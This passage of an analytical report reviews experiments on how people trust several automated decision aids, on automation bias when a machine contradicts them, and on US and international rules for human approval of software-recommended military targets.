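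The students who had information are therefore the better test. Their trust ratings came closer to each drone's actual accuracy, so they were telling the drones apart. But the information raised their own accuracy only slightly, and Shaw concludes that it did not eliminate the system-wide effect. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, evidently report the same experiment or a very similar one. They found that when one drone was inaccurate, students with performance information were less accurate, checked more often, spent longer on each check and trusted the other drones less, although those drones were always right.

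This extra checking could easily cause mistakes. Every label from the three good drones was correct, so unless time ran out, a wrong answer on one of their targets meant that the student had overruled a correct label, probably after a hurried look at a photograph.

Students who were told that three drones were perfect still checked them, and the reason is unclear. They may not have fully believed the figures. They may also have found it easier to follow one rule for every photograph than to look up which drone had sent it. They would then have treated all the drones alike despite trusting them differently, which would explain why the information changed their ratings more than their performance. An experimenter could test this second explanation by showing each drone's accuracy next to its label when the student makes a decision, so that there is nothing to remember or look up.

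The experiment also combined advance information with feedback, so it can't show which of the two improved the students' ratings. This matters in practice because a commander could tell operators before a mission how well each aid did in tests, but feedback on real targets may come too late to help.

### Different shapes and different voices

If people group the drones together because they look the same, making them look different might help. Kluck and colleagues (2018), whose experiment Lopez and colleagues summarise, tested this with a target identification task. Half the participants supervised four similar-looking drones, and the other half four that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Compliance and trust ratings showed system-wide trust in both groups.

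Distinctive drones should be easier to remember, so this result counts against the idea that people merely forget which drone made the mistake. But participants had little reason to think that wing shape affects how well software recognises a vehicle. Labels pointing to a relevant difference, such as "older camera" or "different software", might have had more effect.

Lopez and colleagues tested voice assistants, in a setting far from target recognition. In a simulated house, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. For half of the students, one assistant controlled all the rooms. For the other half, each room had its own assistant with its own name and voice. The lights in every room worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. Control of the living room lights then dropped to 60% reliability for 48 trials, while the other rooms stayed perfect.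 After each failure, the assistant said it had been unable to adjust the living room lights.

| | One voice | Four voices |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room (0 to 100), before and after | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms, before and after | 46 → 65 | 45 → 42 |
| Trials on which students used the living room assistant | 35% → 28% | 35% → 22% |
| Trials on which students used the assistant for other rooms | 34% → 51% | 36% → 35% |

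(The figures for the other rooms are averages of the three that Lopez and colleagues report.)

Lopez and colleagues conclude that four voices encouraged component-specific trust, because only trust in the living room changed significantly. With one voice, trust in all four rooms changed, which they see as a sign of system-wide trust. But trust in the three good rooms rose rather than fell, from 46 to 65. Those rooms never failed, so the rise brought trust closer to their actual reliability. If the aim is for people to tell good aids from bad ones, the single voice did better, because by the end students with one voice trusted the good rooms 44 points more than the bad one, compared with 18 points for students with four voices.

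The researchers acknowledge that the students with one voice may just have been learning how good the assistant was. The experiment had no group whose lights all kept working for the full 60 trials, which would have shown how much trust rises with practice alone. The number of voices also did not significantly change how often students used the assistants (p = 0.30), although the averages in the last row differ quite a lot.

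A faulty aid may also make the other aids look better by comparison. Lopez and colleagues cite an earlier example from Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*. This contrast corresponds to a weight *w* above 1 in the averaging formula. At 1.2, the operator in the first example would treat the good aids as 96.75% reliable and the faulty one as 54.75% reliable. Contrast and pull-down could occur in the same group and partly cancel out, so an unchanged average doesn't prove that everyone judged each aid separately.

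Time spent with the system could matter more than its appearance. Lopez and colleagues note that three studies, including both of Lee and Moray's, ran over several days and are among the few that found component-specific trust. Most of the others gave students less than an hour with the system. Operators who work with the same drones for months might therefore distinguish between them better than the gauge experiments suggest. But Lee and Moray's participants could take over any subsystem by hand, which may have made them think about each one separately.

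### When distrust ought to spread

In the gauge experiments, distrusting the perfect aids was a mistake because the experimenters had made the aids' errors independent of one another. But real drones often carry copies of the same recognition software, which tend to share errors. Shaw similarly notes that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only if the parts of the system differ.

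Suppose an operator whose drones have just reached new terrain thinks there is a 90% chance that the recognition software works well there and is right 95% of the time, and a 10% chance that it works badly and is right only 60% of the time. The operator should then expect 91.5% of recommendations to be right. If one drone gets three of its first ten recommendations wrong, the chance that the software works badly there rises from 10% to about 70%, because such a record is about 20 times as likely if it works badly.

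If every drone carries the same software over the same kind of ground, the operator should expect only about 71% of any drone's recommendations to be right, even from drones that have not yet made a mistake. If the drones' faults are unrelated, the operator should still expect 91.5% of the other drones' recommendations to be right, and lowering trust in them to 71% would be a serious error.

Operators should also distrust the other drones less once those drones prove reliable. If a second drone over the same ground gets its first ten recommendations right, that record is about 100 times as likely to come from software that works well as from software that doesn't. The first drone then probably has a fault of its own, such as a dirty lens or a badly aimed camera. Participants in the gauge experiments eventually had similar evidence, because they had repeatedly seen the other aids succeed.

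Surveys of passengers and drivers are harder to interpret. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and everyone rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat monitor. Another 120 people did the same for a rental car, which for some had a faulty low-fuel light. In both surveys, average trust was lower after a failure. Rice and colleagues conclude that distrust spread to the other devices, but their statistical test of the failure's effect combines all five devices, including the one that failed, and they report no separate test for the four that worked.

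Respondents who said they felt negatively about automation failures lost the most trust in the working devices. This feeling explained about a fifth of the variation in lost trust, and none of the other traits measured, such as age, gender or education, predicted it. Rice and colleagues see this as evidence of a widespread tendency. But respondents knew only that the other devices belonged to the same aircraft or car, so someone who thinks a faulty oxygen system could be a sign of poor maintenance has a fair reason to trust the flaps a little less.

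When drones run identical software, an operator with component-specific trust can still blame one drone's aid for errors caused by the terrain. For example, drone 3 may get 60% of its recommendations right while the other three drones get 95% because only drone 3 is flying over snow. An operator who decides that drone 3 is bad and sends drone 1 over the snow instead will get the same errors from drone 1. A record for each combination of software and terrain would be more useful than one for each aircraft. The gauge and drone experiments tied the fault to one particular aid, so they can't show whether people would make this mistake.

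Lopez and colleagues mention that a designer might want system-wide trust in a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works, because the operator should stop using all of them when one fails. But the operator can stop the plant without believing that the other subsystems are faulty. Similarly, if a strike requires two drones to agree on a target and one of them is unreliable, the pair can't confirm the target, however good the other drone is.

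Judging each aid separately also takes time. If the operator checks ten recommendations for each drone, an aid that is right 60% of the time will make two or more errors in about 95% of cases, while one that is right 95% of the time will do so in only about 9%. Ten checks are therefore enough to find most seriously faulty aids. At eight seconds a check, this takes a little over five minutes for four drones, but it would take 53 minutes for a swarm of 40, in which the drones coordinate among themselves while the operator directs the group.

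An operator of a swarm will probably have to judge the group as a whole, and the experiments above, with at most four drones or eight gauges, don't show how well people do that when a few members degrade. Under the averaging model, the main danger in a large group is that nobody notices a faulty aid. In a swarm of 40, one aid that is right 70% of the time hardly lowers trust in the 39 perfect ones, but the operator treats it as 84.6% reliable. If several members degrade together because they share software, the average falls further, and the operator is right to trust the whole group less. Swarm members may also pass detections to one another, so a false mark from one drone can draw others towards it. The operator would then have good reason to doubt the group's reports even if the other 39 recognition aids work perfectly.

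## Human approval of machine-recommended military targets

A person usually has to approve a military strike on a target that software has recommended. That person has to establish that the aid has identified the object correctly, that attacking it would be lawful, and that the information is still current.

A recognition aid only helps identify a target. Even if it correctly marks an enemy truck, the law of war still requires the approver to ask whether the truck is serving as an ambulance, and whether the expected harm to civilians nearby would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The image may also be old. A truck that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour is ten kilometres away after 15 minutes, and another vehicle may have parked in its place.

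An aid's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many of its recommendations are fit to approve. Suppose 95% of its marks are correct, 90% of the correctly marked objects may lawfully be attacked, and the information about 90% of those is still current. Only 77% of the recommendations are then sound in all three respects. If an approver rejected every wrong identification but checked nothing else, 81% of the approved recommendations would be sound.

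### When a robot disagrees

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond when a machine contradicts them about a simulated drone target. In the first experiment, 135 students each did 12 trials. Each trial began with eight aerial photographs of buildings, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say which symbol it had carried.

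After a student gave an answer, a humanoid robot agreed with it half of the time and disagreed the other half, regardless of whether it was correct. The student then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but the students didn't know that its advice was random and never learned whether their answers were correct. A second experiment repeated the task online with 423 American adults.

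| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first answer when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Some online participants had a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box, and they changed their answers in 65% of disagreements, compared with 68% for the humanoid. This makes the result more relevant to a recognition aid, which has no face or voice.

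The students' figures imply that they changed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed, so they could still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The online figures are harder to interpret. If the online participants had changed right and wrong answers equally often, about 45% of their final answers would have been right. The reported figure of 41.3% suggests that they changed right answers more often, but Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite.

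Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The advice was worthless, but the participants had little chance to find that out. A student who is right 72% of the time and a robot that is right 90% of the time would disagree on about a third of trials. Six disagreements in 12 trials are only about twice as likely with a random robot as with the accurate one. The accurate robot would also be right in 78% of disagreements, so a student who assumed that the robot was competent had reason to change even more answers. The experiments do show that people assumed the robot was competent without evidence. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

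Participants who kept their first answer had been more confident in it (about 66 on a scale from 0 to 100) than those who changed it (about 50). Participants were also less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than "enemies" to "civilians". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to refrain from it. This is mildly reassuring, since an aid that marks civilians as a target is giving bad advice to do harm.

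Participants in these experiments could not check what they had seen, because the symbol had gone by the time the photograph came back. An operator who disagrees with an aid about a target can usually look at it again, so the results apply mainly to images too poor to resolve the disagreement. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with military personnel. Trained operators would presumably start out more confident, which should make them harder to sway.

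### Ten aircraft and an adviser

In a survey experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to look at images of aircraft and judge whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The shapes of the wings and tail distinguished the two. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

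An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Random advice would contradict about half of all answers. Participants presumably changed very few answers that the advice matched, so they must have changed about 46% of those it contradicted. That is a smaller share than in the drone experiments, perhaps because these participants had seen some of the evidence for themselves.

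Unlike the drone experiments, this experiment also compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human analyst. Participants deferred most often to the human analyst when the advisers were well tested, but more often to the algorithm when the advisers were still in testing. Much of the deference to machines in such experiments may therefore be deference to any second opinion.

The main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers on an algorithm's advice. They changed 25% of their answers, compared with about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be true, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was right about half of the time.

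Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the fairly junior personnel who would do this job. But in the practice rounds, their participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of five aircraft, barely better than guessing, even though they had no time limit and could see the whole aircraft. This is evidence against the comparison, because any air force would train its operators to do better.

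A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the comparison group. They also changed their answers less often, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's summary tables give 14% against 23%, while its text gives 6.5% against 11.6%. The cadets changed nearly twice as many answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group changed about as many for each.

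Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference. The cadets' skill at the task could also explain much of it. In the original survey, people with perfect practice scores changed 18% of their answers on an algorithm's advice, compared with over 25% for people who got every practice aircraft wrong. The cadets also took part three years later than the public, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Still, the cadets differed enough from the public that the original survey's percentages shouldn't be applied to trained operators.

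### What governments require

The main American rule is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An official summary by the U.S. Department of War, the department's newer name, adds that people who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapons must also have proved reliable under realistic conditions.

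The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level. The standard therefore sets no minimum time for approving a target and doesn't specify what evidence the approver must see.

The directive also excludes unarmed aircraft and systems that aren't weapons. Software that runs on an unarmed reconnaissance drone and recommends targets for someone else to strike seems to fall outside it, although the law of war still binds whoever orders the strike. Such boundaries are contentious, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

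A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, required the defence department to update its 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement. The 90 days ended in early September, so a new version may already have replaced the 2023 directive.

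A US Senate committee's draft defence bill, completed in June, would write the same phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't say what this judgement would consist of.

The US military's targeting doctrine, which describes how it chooses what to attack, isn't public. Bloomberg reporters saw a revision from April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions today and envisions future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". That would shift control from something like management by consent towards management by exception. The doctrine also warns against relying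 too heavily on AI output without human control, according to the Russian news site Mail.ru. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the statement doesn't contradict the doctrine's passage about future systems.

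Two international texts address automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Kahn and colleagues quote the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand its limitations and are less prone to this bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, but nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. A provisional May 2025 text from a United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

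The Cove, an Australian Army publication, has offered draft procedures for units to adapt because formal doctrine has yet to provide them.

### What is known about practice

Public accounts of current systems give more detail about speed than about checking. Kahn and colleagues summarise reports on the Maven Smart System, the American targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. Before 2026, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. According to press reports, US Central Command used it in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders for decisions in minutes instead of hours or days, and struck thousands of targets in a short period.

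These figures don't show how long anyone spent on a target. Suppose a cell of 20 has ten people on duty at any time and handles 1,000 recommendations a day. Each recommendation gets about 14 minutes of one person's time if all ten do nothing but review them, and less than three minutes if only two do. The staffing figures and the older accuracy figures for Maven mentioned earlier also don't show how often the software is wrong now.

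The best-known claim about review time concerns Israel's operations in Gaza, where the military has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets. Early press reports said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike Lavender proposed. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. Citing later press reports, they argue that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. That argument doesn't rule out very short reviews, because a commander can accept a low level of confidence and also give reviewers very little time.

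Holbrook and colleagues mention US Army software that identifies targets for a drone to destroy if a human operator agrees.

### How the experiments compare with real approval

The survey participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft, which is realistic if the early reports about Lavender were right. If approvers usually have several minutes, the experiment leaves out most of the checking they could do.

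In both experiments, about half of the advice was wrong, and this affects the results more than anything else in their design. Given how often the students changed their answers, they would correct about 10 mistakes and introduce 19 over 100 trials with the random robot. If they responded the same way to a robot that was right 95% of the time, and its errors were unrelated to theirs, they would correct about 19 mistakes and introduce two.

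It is unclear how often military approvers would receive wrong advice. In the earlier example of rare targets, nearly three quarters of the alerts were false, so an approver would face worse advice than the students did. A targeting system that combines drone images with other intelligence might propose mostly real targets. Approvers would then rarely see an error, and a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people follow more wrong advice from consistently accurate aids than from aids whose accuracy varies.

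The lack of feedback in the drone experiments may be realistic, since a force may never learn whom it hit. Holbrook and colleagues also note that feedback can be systematically wrong, for instance if officials assume the people killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. An approver who learned from such feedback would come to trust the aid too much.

Refusing a strike can also cause harm. Holbrook and colleagues told participants that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so holding fire was not automatically the safe choice. The aircraft task involved only identification. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make an approver more inclined to refuse. A commander who wants more strikes per day could easily reverse that inclination. Neither experiment included a superior, a quota or a queue.

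### Safeguard or formality

One argument for human approval as a safeguard is that a person may have information the aid lacks, such as that a convoy is due to evacuate a hospital, or that the building next to a correctly identified naval base is a school. In 2026 the Pentagon was investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children when it hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. Better recognition of naval bases wouldn't have protected the school, whether or not software proposed that target.

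People also seem reluctant to let machines decide moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who had a robot adviser often doubted that a computer could judge right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. But these are participants' own written accounts of their decisions, which may not show how much the robot influenced them. Someone can also doubt a computer's ability to make moral judgments and still accept its identification of people on a roof as armed.

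Human judgement alone does not guarantee correct targeting, as even its defenders acknowledge. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends human judgement by drawing on his experience with an Army Ranger platoon during a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

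Critics of approval worry more about the opposite failure, that operators could become passive recipients of a machine's output. Kahn and colleagues cite several scholars who give this warning, among them Dorsey and Bo, but reply that it would mostly be human error unless procedures required operators to carry out recommendations without thinking. That exception may be broader than they intend, because a procedure can have the same effect without an explicit instruction if it allows ten seconds per target or shows the approver only the image that the software has already marked. Horowitz and Kahn describe a case of this kind from 2003, when Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. The automated system misidentified aircraft, and established practice favoured leaving it on its automatic settings.

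A common proposal is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice, or giving advice only on request. But in both experiments, participants gave their own answer before the advice came, and many still abandoned that answer. Committing first probably helps more when people still have something they can check after seeing the advice.

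The disagreement is partly about facts that a force could find out. Refusal rates alone can't settle them, because an approver who refuses two recommendations in 100 could be careful and have an aid that is right 98% of the time, or careless and have a much worse aid. A force would learn more by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong and withdrawing them before anyone could fire. An approver who catches 80% of such errors would have only about one chance in 400 of catching ten or fewer out of 20. Some of the inserted recommendations should show real enemy vehicles beside a school or in a photograph taken an hour ago, because otherwise the test would measure only how well approvers repeat the aid's job of recognizing targets.
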